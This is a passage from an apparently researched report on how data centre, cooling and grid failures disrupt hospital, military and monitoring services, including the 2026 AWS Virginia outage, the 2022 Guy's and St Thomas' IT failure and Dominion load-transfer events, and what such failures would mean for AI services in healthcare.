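On the evening of 7 May 2026, several chillers failed at once in an AWS data hall in northern Virginia. Servers began losing power at 7:20 p.m. local time as the hall overheated. AWS's notices, collected in IsDown's *Ongoing AWS issues impacting multiple services* (2026), show that the company restored power to some equipment shortly after midnight but was still adding cooling capacity at 6:54 a.m. The affected products included SageMaker, which customers use to build and run machine-learning models. Philips reposted the notices on its health-care platform's status page, where the incident was labelled "minor". That page does not describe any loss of Philips's own services.

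This outage cannot count as evidence of climate risk unless its cause is known. AWS had not said whether equipment, outside conditions or both caused it, according to The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia*. AWS promises a public summary after its most serious failures, but as of 12 July it had not listed one for this outage.

The fullest account comes from a customer, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, where nearly all trading stopped at 7:48 p.m. and did not fully resume until 3:49 a.m. Coinbase's *A postmortem of our May 7, 2026 outage* (2026) blames the company's own design and a defect in an AWS product.

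Coinbase ran its matching engine, which pairs buyers with sellers, in a single building. A majority of the engine's five servers must agree on the order of trades, and Coinbase kept them together because messages between zones would add too much delay. At 9:29 p.m., AWS shut down servers in the overheated building, including three of the five, which left the engine without a majority.

Coinbase had no automatic way to move the engine to another zone. The software would not start unless it could find all five servers, so engineers had to change the code during the outage. They then built a new group of servers elsewhere and restored a majority at 12:06 a.m.

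Trading stayed closed for almost four more hours, largely because of a failure in Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs. AWS runs Kafka for Coinbase as a managed service. One server leads each stream of messages, and if it fails, the service should promote another that holds a copy. Coinbase says a defect in AWS's control software prevented this. Programs could no longer write messages, which stopped the system that calculates fees and therefore the one that quotes prices. Engineers moved the streams by hand at 3 a.m., and the last backlog cleared at 2 p.m.

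Trading stopped an hour and 41 minutes before the matching engine lost its majority, so that cannot have caused the initial halt. The Kafka fault is the likelier cause, although the engine's servers may already have been having problems. The distinction matters because running the engine in a single building was a known compromise, whereas Coinbase had expected Kafka to survive. The Stack quotes the company as saying it had enough copies to withstand the loss of a zone. One of its Kafka clusters covered only two zones, which slowed recovery, but Coinbase says the defect affected three-zone clusters similarly.

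Coinbase has an interest in sharing the blame, and its account has changed. According to The Next Web's *Coinbase cut 700 jobs on Monday, lost $394 million on Thursday*, Coinbase first said that failures spread across several zones, while AWS reported trouble in only one. A control-software defect that reached copies in healthy zones could reconcile the two accounts, but AWS would have to confirm that.

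In *Reliability fail*, an issue of a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely calls the lack of automatic failover "incredibly amateurish" for a company of Coinbase's size. Coinbase had promised to review how it spread its systems across regions after an AWS outage in October 2025 stopped its trading for three hours. The criticism is fair, because the need for speed explains why the five servers share a building but not why there was no standby group in another zone. Coinbase has since promised to improve its standby arrangements and hold regular drills.

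Few safety-critical AI services have Coinbase's reason for using one building. The delay between zones is far shorter than the gap that even a missile-warning aid can tolerate, so operators can run copies in several zones without noticeably slowing the service.

Some companies came through the same failure with little trouble. ScyllaDB and MongoDB both run databases for customers on AWS. ScyllaDB (2026) reported limited effects on some clusters at first, then no data loss, slowdown or customer impact while it replaced a few servers. MongoDB's system repaired damaged servers where it could and placed new ones in healthy zones, according to MongoDB's *AWS Availability Zone use1-az4 in US-EAST-1 Region is Impaired* (2026). These are short statements by companies about their own products, so they do not rule out harm to individual customers. They suggest that software that already had copies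 elsewhere could survive the loss of the hall. They cannot be used to estimate a success rate, because companies whose failover works may publish little or nothing about it.

### The loss of several sites in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones knocked out two of the three AWS zones in the United Arab Emirates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Fortune (2026) reports that a drone also damaged a site in Bahrain, a separate AWS region, and that water from firefighting added to the damage at some sites. The strikes show what happens when a region loses more than one zone, but because they were acts of war, they provide no evidence of how often heat or grid faults disable data centres.

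Backup generators cannot keep a site running while emergency services need its power off. At one of the Emirati sites, firefighters shut off both the mains supply and the generators, according to an AWS notice quoted by 404 Media.

A database with one replica in each of the three Emirati zones would have been left with only one, too few for a majority. Apigee lost its majority in London because of a placement error, but in the Emirates even correctly placed replicas would have lost theirs. In *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, Christian (2026) argues that standard cloud redundancy failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

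Anyone who moved workloads from the Emirates to the neighbouring region in Bahrain at the start of March would have gained only about three weeks. MongoDB at first expected databases in Bahrain to keep working because only one zone there had failed, according to its notices on the strikes, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026). On 24 March, Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026) reported trouble in a second zone. By 1 April, MongoDB's customers in Bahrain could not run their databases, move them or restore them from backups. MongoDB had been recommending regions in the United States, Europe and Asia since early March.

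AWS's forecasts of the repair time were far too optimistic. On 2 March it expected recovery to take at least a day, but by 30 April it expected several months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). In mid-September it announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the Emirati zones or only in Bahrain (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). AWS acknowledged that the damage in Bahrain had exceeded what it designs its multi-zone services to withstand (notice summarised in InfoQ, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026).

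Customers with copies in distant regions did much better. MongoDB told customers with database replicas elsewhere that they might notice little or no effect. Careem, a Dubai company, moved its systems overnight and resumed operations, according to daily.dev. AWS said in September that most customers had re-established themselves in other regions using backups or data they could still reach, though it gave no figures. Failover was not always automatic. On the day of the strikes, Snowflake's *AWS* (2026) advised data-service customers with copies elsewhere to start the switch themselves, so someone had to be available to decide.

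A heatwave or grid collapse that disabled several zones would rarely destroy the buildings, so most data should survive and most services should return within hours or days. The Gulf outages are therefore a poor guide to how long a climate-related outage would last, though they are useful evidence that zones can fail together.

Using a distant site can also create a legal problem. MongoDB reminded customers to consider data-residency rules, which limit where they may store information. A hospital that must keep patient records in its own country may have no distant region it can legally use unless it gets an exemption before an emergency.

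### Starting replacements and detecting failures

Customers who waited for a failure before starting replacement servers had trouble in each of these regions. Capacity ran short in London. In Virginia, AWS advised customers to launch replacements in other zones but warned that this would take longer than usual. In the Emirates, AWS restricted new launches, according to its notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*, so customers could not freely launch servers even in the surviving zone.

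In November 2026, a fault in Tokyo left customers struggling to start or connect new servers for almost six hours, mainly in one zone, while existing servers kept working (AWS, 2026). AWS did not attribute the fault to power or cooling. A service with a second copy already running would have been fine, but one that planned to create a copy after a failure would have had no protection during those hours, at least in that zone.

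Finding replacement capacity after an outage begins is likely to be even harder for large AI models. Haranas quotes Justin Copie, the head of a company that works with AWS, as saying that people do not realise how scarce inference capacity is. An operator can avoid this search by keeping the model loaded on processors in a second zone, but must then pay for them all year.

Failover also depends on knowing that something has failed. In London, late notifications left AlloyDB databases waiting. In Tokyo, the fault caused health data for working servers to go missing, which could set off some customers' alarms. Software that treats missing data as a failure might have abandoned a healthy server and tried to start a new one when launches were failing. AWS told customers to rely on their own health measurements. For a hospital, that would mean regularly sending the AI service a test case with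 a known answer and alerting staff if the reply is late or wrong.

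## What hospitals, armed forces and monitoring services report when computing fails

On 19 July 2022, the day Google and Oracle lost servers in London, Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals lost both of their data centres. Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust, the public health-care body that runs the hospitals, investigated what had broken and whether any patient had come to harm, and published the results in *Review of the Guy's and St Thomas' IT Critical Incident* (2023). The failed systems were general hospital computing, such as patient records, prescribing and test ordering, not AI.

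### Two data centres on the hottest day

The data centre at Guy's used air-conditioning units installed in 2006. Secure IT, the company that serviced them, said they were designed for an outdoor temperature of 32°C but could run above that for short periods. They had kept working at 38°C in July 2019 and at 37°C the day before the failure. London reached 40.3°C on 19 July 2022, the day of the failure.

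The first high-temperature alert at Guy's came at 11:29, when the hall was at 26°C. At 12:18 high pressure shut down one of the cooling units, and 17 more shutdowns followed over 40 minutes. By 14:16 the hall had reached 50.3°C, about 30 degrees above normal. The outdoor temperature, the design limit and the order of events are all known in this case, and they point to the hot weather as the cause.

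Some of the cooling at St Thomas' kept working. Its condensers, the outdoor units that release the heat, stood in a covered space beneath a building, where they drew in some of their own hot exhaust. After a unit shut down in hot weather in 2018, Secure IT recommended moving the condensers. The trust instead widened the mesh around them, fitted cowls to the fans and installed a large extractor. The best alternative space, at a car park entrance, was later used for the Covid response.

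Computer Weekly's *Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Trust warned in 2018 about datacentre cooling* (2023) rightly describes the warning as never fully acted on, but the warning concerned St Thomas', and the site that lost its cooling completely was Guy's. The known weakness at St Thomas' may have drawn attention away from Guy's. Four days before the failure, a manager told staff that they might need to hose down the condensers at St Thomas' but did not mention Guy's. When hosing became necessary, a broken hose connector delayed the work at St Thomas', and staff at Guy's had trouble finding a water supply on the roof.

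In July 2022, the trust was also still reviewing a £195,000 request, submitted in March, to replace the cooling units at Guy's.

The risk had meanwhile dropped out of the trust's records. The trust scores each risk by multiplying likelihood by consequence, each rated out of five. In July 2018 its IT department scored overheating at St Thomas' at 20, then reduced the score to 10 after the improvements. In January 2020 it closed the entry and merged it with four others, and by 2022 no open IT risk mentioned heat or air conditioning. The trust's auditors looked at the main risk registers of several other NHS organisations and found no such entry.

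### Why the second site gave no protection

The two data centres backed each other up. This would have worked for a fire or a burst pipe at one of them, but they were less than two miles apart and had the same weather. As Guy's overheated, staff prepared to move its services to St Thomas', according to plan. At 14:22, before they could, disks in the main storage system at St Thomas' began to fail.

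The storage system grouped its disks in sets of 20 to 22, and a set could survive the loss of two. More disks failed through the afternoon and evening, and others failed while engineers tried to rebuild the sets. Because both sites had failed together, the software that copied data between them was left in a state that neither the trust nor its contractor could resolve.

The trust was puzzled that the storage failed, because the equipment was rated to 40°C and the peak it recorded at St Thomas' was 36.2°C. It suggests that heat, old disks and very dry air, which encourages static discharges, probably caused the failure together. But the true peak may have been higher, because the trust logged the 36.2°C reading at 14:16, the same minute that e-mail alerts from the site stopped working. One of the cooling compressors had tripped four minutes earlier. An hour before that, a sensor on one shelf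 of equipment had already shown 43°C, although these sensors normally read hotter than the air in the room.

Guy's got much hotter than St Thomas' but did far better. Staff at Guy's began a controlled shutdown of equipment at 13:34, and the data centre was working again by 09:15 the next morning. The storage at St Thomas' stayed on and suffered physical damage. Staff may have left it on because it was the backup, though the trust does not say so. If that was the reason, the failover plan made the losses worse by keeping the last working site running in conditions it could not withstand.

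### Six weeks to restore 371 systems

At 15:00 the trust told staff to move all clinical work to paper. Doctors could not open patients' records, so they relied on what patients and relatives could remember. They ordered tests and prescribed drugs on paper forms, which many of them had never used. The trust had asked non-clinical staff to work from home because of the heat, so fewer people were on site to help. On 3 August a new group of junior doctors arrived on their normal rotation and had to learn the hospital and the paper procedures at the same time.

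The hospitals stayed open, but in the two weeks when the main patient systems were down, the trust carried out 68% of its usual number of diagnostic tests, 71% of planned surgical admissions and 84% of outpatient appointments. It sent some patients with urgent heart, blood-vessel and transplant needs to other hospitals, where staff could still see records.

Wi-Fi came back on 20 July. The emergency department's system began to return on 24 July, though with faults. Wards could order blood tests and scans electronically again on 28 July, and electronic prescribing followed a day later. Most clinical functions were working by the end of August, about six weeks after the failure. The trust ended the critical incident on 21 September, when some data was still inaccessible.

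The cooling had recovered within hours, so it accounts for very little of this time. The trust had 371 IT systems, built up over many years, and had to restore them in a particular order because they exchanged data. It had worked out an order in 2020, but the list was stored on one of the damaged disks, and some systems depended on each other in ways nobody had recorded. Only a few employees understood the older systems well enough to guide the work, and outside engineers would not have helped much, because they would have had to ask the same few people. Replacement storage took about four weeks to arrive.

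A hospital that adds an AI service to its computer systems has one more to restore after a failure. Staff would probably restore it late, after the records and test results that it reads.

### What the trust recorded as harm

Between 19 July and the end of September, staff reported 5,726 incidents, 166 of them linked to the outage. The trust classed 145 of the 166 as causing no harm and 20 as causing low harm. The low-harm cases were mostly small delays and medication errors. In one, staff did not follow up an MRI report for two weeks.

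The remaining incident was the most serious. A pancreas became available for a patient awaiting a transplant, but the surgical team could not go ahead because they would not have been able to see blood results and other critical observations promptly after the operation. Another patient received one of the donor organs, but the pancreas went unused. The trust classed this as moderate harm. The first patient later had a successful transplant.

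The trust found no severe harm and no deaths caused by the outage. A medical examiner flagged two deaths for review, and investigators found no connection to the outage in either case. Neighbouring hospitals, local doctors and the ambulance service also reported no harm.

These results deserve some weight because an outside doctor from NHS England chaired the harm review, and investigators checked deaths, complaints, missed appointments and emergency admissions to critical care instead of waiting for staff to report problems. But the count is probably too low. Staff filed fewer incident reports than usual during the outage, the team examined only a 30% sample of the critical care admissions, and the review was still open when the trust published its figures. The thousands of tests and appointments that did not happen would be the most likely source of delayed diagnoses, which can take months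 to cause visible harm.

Keeping the figure low also put heavy strain on staff. One senior clinician described crying on many nights from worry about having missed something. The outage shows that skilled people can keep patients largely safe for weeks using paper records, provided that they do less work, send the riskiest cases elsewhere and accept a good deal of strain. A hospital that employed fewer people because of an AI service would have less capacity to do this.

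### What the trust decided to change

The trust's board accepted all 29 recommendations. Several address earlier plans that nobody had tested. Staff are to rehearse measures such as hosing the condensers before extreme weather arrives, and to cover all critical equipment, not only the sites with known problems. The IT department is to hold recovery drills, possibly including a full outage, and to keep a map of how its systems depend on each other. The recommendations also include a procedure for clinical decisions that doctors must make with incomplete information.

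The trust plans to combine cloud and on-site computing. If it chose a distant cloud site, London's weather would not affect the systems there. Arup, an engineering firm hired by the trust, expects London to exceed 40°C about once every three years by 2050. It advised the trust to replace old cooling units, as they wear out, with equipment that has higher temperature limits. Arup estimated that climate-related replacements across the trust's four main hospital sites would cost £25.3 million over five years.

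A new electronic record system was due to replace about 70 of the 371 systems in April 2023. Having fewer systems should speed recovery, but it also makes more of the hospital depend on a single supplier. This kind of dependence affected two Belgian hospitals in June 2026, when heat disrupted a data centre belonging to their patient-record supplier. According to Dutch IT Channel's *Belgische ziekenhuizen stellen operaties uit door hitte in EPD-datacenter*, both hospitals postponed planned operations, and the one in Ghent sent emergency patients elsewhere.

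### Portsmouth in June 2026

The same heatwave disrupted several English hospitals. Queen Alexandra Hospital in Portsmouth declared a critical incident on 24 June after several chillers failed. Portsmouth Hospitals University NHS Trust (2026) reported that rising temperatures had affected its digital systems, operating theatres, scanners and the laboratories where doctors treat blocked heart arteries. The hospital postponed some planned care but kept emergency services open.

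The chillers were running again by the next day, but Portsmouth Hospitals University NHS Trust said that hot weather was slowing the cooling of vital equipment and that staff were restoring services gradually for safety. On 27 June the trust ended the incident and reported that all digital and clinical systems were working.

Portsmouth ended its incident in three days, while Guy's and St Thomas' took about nine weeks. The most likely reason is that Portsmouth's storage survived, since its statements do not mention lost data or damaged servers. However, these are short public notices written during the incident, and they omit the indoor temperatures, the chillers' design limit and any count of harm. They refer only to "digital infrastructure", but ServerNews' *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* (2026), a Russian trade report, cites the magazine Datacenter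 Dynamics for the detail that the chillers served a data centre on the hospital site.

Other hospitals lost medical equipment. Digital Health's *NHS hospitals declare critical incidents as heat causes IT failures* (2026) reports that the hospitals in Norwich had no working MRI scanners on 25 June because heat and humidity had disabled the scanners' own cooling. Healthcare Management's *Critical incidents still in force following extreme heat disruption* (2026) reports that the Norwich trust cancelled appointments for 362 patients. Digital Health also cites a doctor at another trust who described overheating servers and a request to turn off lights and non-essential computers.

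Queen Alexandra Hospital had also lost power in August 2024. Portsmouth Hospitals University NHS Trust reported in *Critical Incident stood down at QA Hospital* (2024) that it had restored its IT, phones and bleeps (the pagers that hospitals use to call doctors to an emergency) the same day. A single power fault had interrupted both the computers and the pagers that a hospital might count on when its computers fail.

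### What the same losses would do to hospital AI

None of these hospitals reported losing an AI service, so the effect of an outage on one has to be inferred from what the service needs to work. An AI tool reads data from hospital systems and sends its results back through them. At Guy's and St Thomas', a tool running in a working data centre elsewhere would have been nearly useless, because the hospital's records and ordering systems and parts of its network were down.

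| AI use | What it needs from the hospital | What returned, and when, at Guy's and St Thomas' | What staff could do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging triage | Scan orders, images and the radiologists' work list | Electronic ordering on wards and in the emergency department, after 9 days | Telephone the radiologist about urgent cases |
| Deterioration alerts | Vital signs and blood results | Electronic notes for new admissions, after 10 days | Score each patient on paper and visit more often |
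| Note-taking | A patient record to file the note in | Electronic notes for outpatients and new admissions, after 10 days | Write notes by hand |

When an imaging triage tool fails, the harm depends on the queue. Suppose 30 scans are waiting and radiologists read ten an hour. With the tool, a scan that shows a bleed in the brain moves to the front and is read about six minutes later. Without it, and with no other sign of urgency, the scan waits three hours. A call from the emergency doctor removes most of that delay, but only if the doctor already suspects a bleed, so an outage would most harm patients whose bleeds nobody suspected. In Norwich, where no MRI scanner was working, an AI tool for reading MRI scans would have had nothing to read even if its own computer had worked.

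Deterioration alerts are the most dangerous of the three to lose. British nurses can calculate an early-warning score by hand from a patient's pulse, breathing, blood pressure and a few other signs, so a ward would still have a fallback. It would be slower, since nurses on many wards take these measurements every few hours, and it would leave out blood results, which an AI model may use. The cancelled transplant is close to a real example. The surgeons judged that they could not safely watch a high-risk patient without prompt results, so they did not operate, but a ward already full of sick patients does not have that choice.

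If a tool that listens to consultations and drafts the notes failed, doctors would mostly lose time, because they could write the notes themselves, as they did before such tools existed. But handwritten notes have to be copied into the electronic record later, and the trust logged copying errors among its incidents. Recordings that the tool had not yet turned into notes could also be lost, and the doctor might not notice until the next appointment.

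These estimates assume that clinicians can still work as well without the tool as they did before they had it, which a study in Poland gives some reason to doubt. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI, before and after clinics introduced a system that highlights possible growths. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

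The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a difference in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. The doctors also knew that they were working without AI, whereas an outage in the middle of a shift would give them no time to adjust. Even so, the study suggests that hospitals should not assume that staff who lose the AI will perform as well as they did before it was introduced.

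### What armed forces disclose

Armed forces publish much less about computing failures than hospitals do. No well-known official report describes a defence AI service stopping because of a power or cooling fault. This lack of reports is weak evidence that it has never happened, because armed forces have good reason to keep such failures secret.

Official documents give some idea of where military computing happens. In December 2022 the US Defense Department awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. It covers unclassified, secret and top-secret work, as well as portable field equipment. Some military computing therefore depends on companies whose civilian services have had documented outages, though classified work runs in separate facilities that may have stronger protection.

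Section 2920 of title 10 of the US Code requires the Defense Department to have energy available for critical missions at each military base at least 99.9% of the time by the end of fiscal year 2030. That still allows almost nine hours without power in a year, so a missile-warning site also needs its own backup. In 2017 the US Army directed bases to be able to supply critical missions for at least 14 days, compared with the 12 hours of fuel that the Uptime Institute requires of commercial data centres. A commercial cloud site has to meet these military requirements only if its contract says so.

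Functions that cannot wait for a distant data centre run on local hardware. Warships and air-defence batteries carry their own computers and generators, so losing a cloud region or a civilian grid would not stop them from tracking a missile. Such a loss could cut off analysis done elsewhere, such as AI sorting of satellite images, and leave crews with less information about approaching threats.

Local equipment can fail unnoticed too. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, examines why a Patriot battery failed to engage an Iraqi missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in February 1991. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. Over more than 100 hours of continuous running, a small rounding error in the battery's timekeeping had grown to about a third of a second, so the battery searched for the missile in the wrong part of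 the sky.

The Patriot's software was not AI, and the system never lost power. The Army had warned crews that very long running times could cause problems, but had not said how long was too long. A battery searching in the wrong place would have seemed to the crew much like one with nothing to track.

### The warning that never reached a hotel

A monitoring failure injured 15 people in Germany in November 2026. It began with an outage of Microsoft 365, Microsoft's e-mail and office software. The cause was in software, so the case is not evidence of climate risk, but it does show that safety can depend on distant computing.

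Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a hidden defect in Windows that affected the servers that connect users to their e-mail. On 12 November, maintenance had taken some of those servers out of use, traffic from Microsoft Teams had moved onto the rest, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft says the system should have handled all three together, but under the extra load the defect made servers stop responding, and traffic was then automatically redistributed. *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a company executive describing the result as a "cascading failure". Redirected work had overloaded Google's healthy zones in a similar way during the London outage of October 2026.

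*The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) reports that some customers lost service for just under a day. Microsoft said the outage also affected its AI assistant Copilot and Defender, which watches for cyberattacks. Copilot is mainly an office tool, however, and Microsoft did not link Copilot's outage to any injury.

The next day, a fault in an automatic dosing system put far too much chlorine into the pool of the Hotel Ling Bao, at the Phantasialand theme park near Cologne. Sharma (2026), in *Last week's Microsoft Outlook outage*, cites the German broadcaster WDR as reporting that the pool's safety system sent its warning by e-mail and staff never received it. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft 365 outage leads to chlorine gas poisoning of 15 hotel guests* adds that about 40 emergency workers attended and four people went to hospital, so the figure of 15 hospitalised in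 Sharma's headline is probably too high.

The explanation comes from the park itself, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Medien* (2026), and the park has an interest in blaming someone else's software. But the dates fit, since 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) puts the disruption on 12 and 13 November. Only the hotel's mail records and the dosing system's log could show when the warning went out and whether someone who read it promptly could have cleared the pool in time.

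Even by the park's account, a dosing fault put the chlorine in the water, and the missing e-mail removed a chance to limit the harm. Rundschau Online's *Outlook-Störung war Grund für 15 Verletzte im Phantasialand* (2026) attributes the injuries to the Outlook fault but leaves out the choice to send an urgent safety warning by e-mail, which can arrive late or sit unread even when the service is working. A poolside siren, or a switch that stopped the dosing pump when chlorine rose too high, would have worked during the outage.

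### Why silence can look like an all-clear

A monitor that sends an alert only when something is wrong is silent both when conditions are safe and when it has failed. Because most days are safe, people learn to assume that no alert means no problem, and they are usually right.

How long a failure can stay hidden depends on how often the monitor normally raises an alert. Take a ward where an AI system sends four alerts a day on average, at random times. The chance of hearing nothing for t hours, even when the system works, is

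P(silence) = e^(−4t/24).

The chance that a working system gives no warning for one hour is about 85%, so nurses can learn almost nothing from an hour of silence. The chance falls to 5% only after 18 hours. A nurse who waited that long to suspect a failure would notice it the next day, but a patient whose heart has stopped needs help within minutes. If warnings come once a year on average, as might be true of a well-kept pool, the chance takes three years to fall to 5%. A missile-warning aid may never raise a genuine alert, so its silence alone can't show that it has failed.

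The danger is greater when the event that creates a hazard also disables the system monitoring it. At St Thomas', the system staff used to monitor the data centre's temperature remotely ran on storage inside that data centre. Staff lost the connection at 13:28, almost an hour before disks began to fail in large numbers, and the e-mail alerts stopped at 14:16. By then, staff knew the site was in trouble and had people there with a hose. If this had happened at night with nobody in the building, the alerts would have stopped just as the heat became dangerous.

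The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a message that the monitor sends at regular intervals to confirm that it is working. A separate device raises an alarm when heartbeats stop arriving. With a heartbeat every minute and an alarm after three missed ones, the nurses would learn of the failure in about three minutes instead of 18 hours. The heartbeat has to travel by the same route as the real warning. Otherwise, a pool controller could keep sending heartbeats over the hotel's own network while its e-mail warnings failed to get through. The alarm needs a different route, or the outage that blocks the warning will also block the alarm.

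## Grid operators' records of data centres in faults and heatwaves

Grid operators measure how much electricity a site draws, so their records can show thousands of megawatts of computing load dropping off the grid at once, but not whether any server stopped. The records also seldom separate AI from other computing. Those from Virginia cover data centres in general, and those from Texas mostly cover cryptocurrency mines.

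### How one line fault moves many sites to backup power

A short circuit on a high-voltage line lowers the voltage across the surrounding area until circuit breakers disconnect the line, usually within a tenth of a second. Many faults, such as those caused by lightning, clear by themselves, so the breakers automatically reconnect the line to test it. If the fault is still there, each attempt causes another voltage dip.

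On 10 July 2024 a failed surge protector on a line in Northern Virginia caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review by the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, reports that the voltage fell to between 25 and 40% of normal during the dips.

A voltage dip reaches every data centre in the area at almost the same moment. UPS units detect it and take over powering the servers, and the grid loses that demand. A battery UPS normally returns the load to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. A rotary UPS starts its diesel engine and usually stays on it until staff switch back by hand. NERC also found that some sites count dips and, after a set number, typically three within a minute, move to backup power until staff reconnect them.

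In 2024, about 1,260 of the roughly 1,500 megawatts of data centre load lost disconnected at the third voltage dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off the grid for hours. The utility's reconnection attempts had triggered the data centres' counters, although the reconnection system and the counters both worked as designed.

When so much demand disappears, power stations briefly produce more than customers use, which speeds up the generators and raises the grid's frequency. Voltage also rises, because lightly loaded lines lose less of it. Capacitor banks, which operators connect to support voltage under heavy load, push it higher still. In 2024, voltage reached 7% above normal. The local utility, Dominion Energy, disconnected nine capacitor banks within seven minutes, according to its slides in NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026).

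### Northern Virginia, 22 July 2026

PJM runs the grid for 67 million people between Washington and Chicago. Its largest load transfer began at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, when a wire pulled out of its connector on a 230-kilovolt line. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents PJM's account and Dominion's preliminary finding that badly tightened bolts had apparently made the joint overheat. A poor joint heats up from the current passing through it, so this was a workmanship fault and not evidence of climate risk.

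Each time the line reconnected, breakers cut off the fault within two or three cycles of the 60-hertz supply (33 to 50 milliseconds). Dominion recorded a first loss of 2,970 megawatts of demand at 07:56:33. Voltage rose, and according to PJM this caused a second group of data centres to leave the grid. Dominion recorded that loss, of 1,099 megawatts, at 07:57:40, ten seconds after the last failed attempt to reconnect the line.

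PJM's and Dominion's timings do not fully agree. PJM's readings show total demand already down by almost 3,800 megawatts at 07:56:45, nearly a minute before Dominion's time for the second loss. Until investigators reconcile the two, they cannot use the timings to establish which sites left the grid because of a voltage dip and which because of high voltage.

Frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz, compared with 60.047 in 2024. PJM reduced power station output and brought the balance between supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, while NERC allows 30. Customers moved their load back to the grid within half an hour. Ting Labs, which runs a network of electrical sensors in homes, independently estimated that frequency took about ten minutes to recover fully. Ting's customers in Northern Virginia reported flickering lights, according to Reuters reporter McLaughlin, but the grid did not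 fail.

Press accounts give anything from 3 to 4 gigawatts for the load that left, largely because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| "More than 3" or "roughly 3" gigawatts | Early estimates from McLaughlin and Ting Labs, close to the first loss of 2,970 MW |
| 3,779 MW | Fall in PJM's total demand, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW |
| 3,869 MW | Fall in demand in Dominion's zone between 07:56 and 07:57 |
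| 4,069 MW | Dominion's two losses added together |

The sum is probably higher than the net fall because some of the first sites had returned to the grid before the last ones left it. PJM's rounded figure of 3,800 megawatts is the best for the whole event. Mughees and colleagues give 3,000 megawatts in one place and 3,800 megawatts in another, which appear to be early and later estimates of the same event.

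### Earlier transfers in Virginia and Texas

*PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, on the grid operator's news site PJM Inside Lines, compares the 2026 transfer with two earlier transfers of about 1,500 megawatts each, in July 2024 and on 17 February 2025. The July 2024 transfer involved 60 data centres, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*. By February 2026 Dominion had recorded several more transfers, of 500 to 1,700 megawatts.

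The transfers have grown, but sites now return to the grid sooner. In Dominion's first two events, the load took more than three hours to come back, while in the later ones most of it returned within about 15 minutes. Less time on backup power uses less fuel and leaves less time for a generator to fail.

The load that left the grid in July 2026 equalled only about 60% of the highest demand recorded in the area's two main clusters of data centres. Dominion found that some data centres stayed connected throughout a fault, however close they were to it, and that sites belonging to the same company sometimes reacted differently to similar voltage dips. A data centre's equipment and settings therefore strongly affect whether it stays connected, and operators can change at least some of them.

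Mughees and colleagues count 26 events in Texas between January 2023 and September 2025 in which more than 100 megawatts disconnected, and they attribute the losses to cryptocurrency sites. But the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, reports in its slides for the NERC conference that a few events involved factories or oil and gas sites, while all the others involved only cryptocurrency sites.

Some of these sites are very sensitive to voltage dips. ERCOT (2024) recorded a 19% fall in demand after voltage on just one of a line's three phases dipped to 84% of normal. ERCOT (2025) reports a far more severe fault in December 2023, when voltage at two mines fell to zero and their combined demand dropped from 146 megawatts to zero.

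The Texas events are good evidence of what large computing loads can do to a grid, but poor evidence about safety-critical AI. Cryptocurrency mines lose only income when their power is interrupted, so they usually do without the batteries and generators that a hospital's cloud provider would have, and their computers may well have stopped during these events.

Ireland is a closer comparison with Virginia because its events involved data centres. Owens, who runs a platform for data on energy and AI, lists four sudden falls in Irish demand, growing from 74 megawatts in January 2022 to 387 in May 2025. Ireland's grid is much smaller than PJM's, so losing 387 megawatts of demand is serious.

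### The dispute over when to disconnect

PJM argues that data centres should be able to ride through such faults, meaning stay connected during a brief disturbance. The line protection worked properly in July 2026, and Emanuel Bernabeu, chair of PJM's Operating Committee, said of the data centres that "we feel they are disconnecting too early". Dominion had also expected them to stay connected, according to its head of utilities, Ed Baine, quoted by Baxtel.

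Data centre operators have good reasons to be cautious. Servers need constant power, so when voltage falls, the equipment supplying them must draw more current. At 40% of normal voltage it would need two and a half times the usual current, and at 25% it would need four times. A UPS cannot draw that much, so it switches to its batteries during a deep dip. Cooling equipment is also sensitive to dips, as the outage at Google's Dutch site showed.

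Counting dips also makes sense because three in a minute suggest that the grid may be about to fail. In July 2024, three more dips followed the first three. If the generators are already running when the grid fails, the site doesn't have to start them before its batteries run out.

Shalin Savalia, an AWS power engineer giving personal views in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, writes that data centres have an incentive to switch to backup power because "a transfer to battery costs nothing and a dropped rack costs everything". The settings made sense for each building, but companies copied their designs from campus to campus, and many sites now react to the same fault in the same way. Savalia wants data centre operators to coordinate their settings with the grid's reconnection attempts and stop using schemes that count voltage dips. That would cost money, and Savalia concedes that some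 existing sites cannot ride through faults at all.

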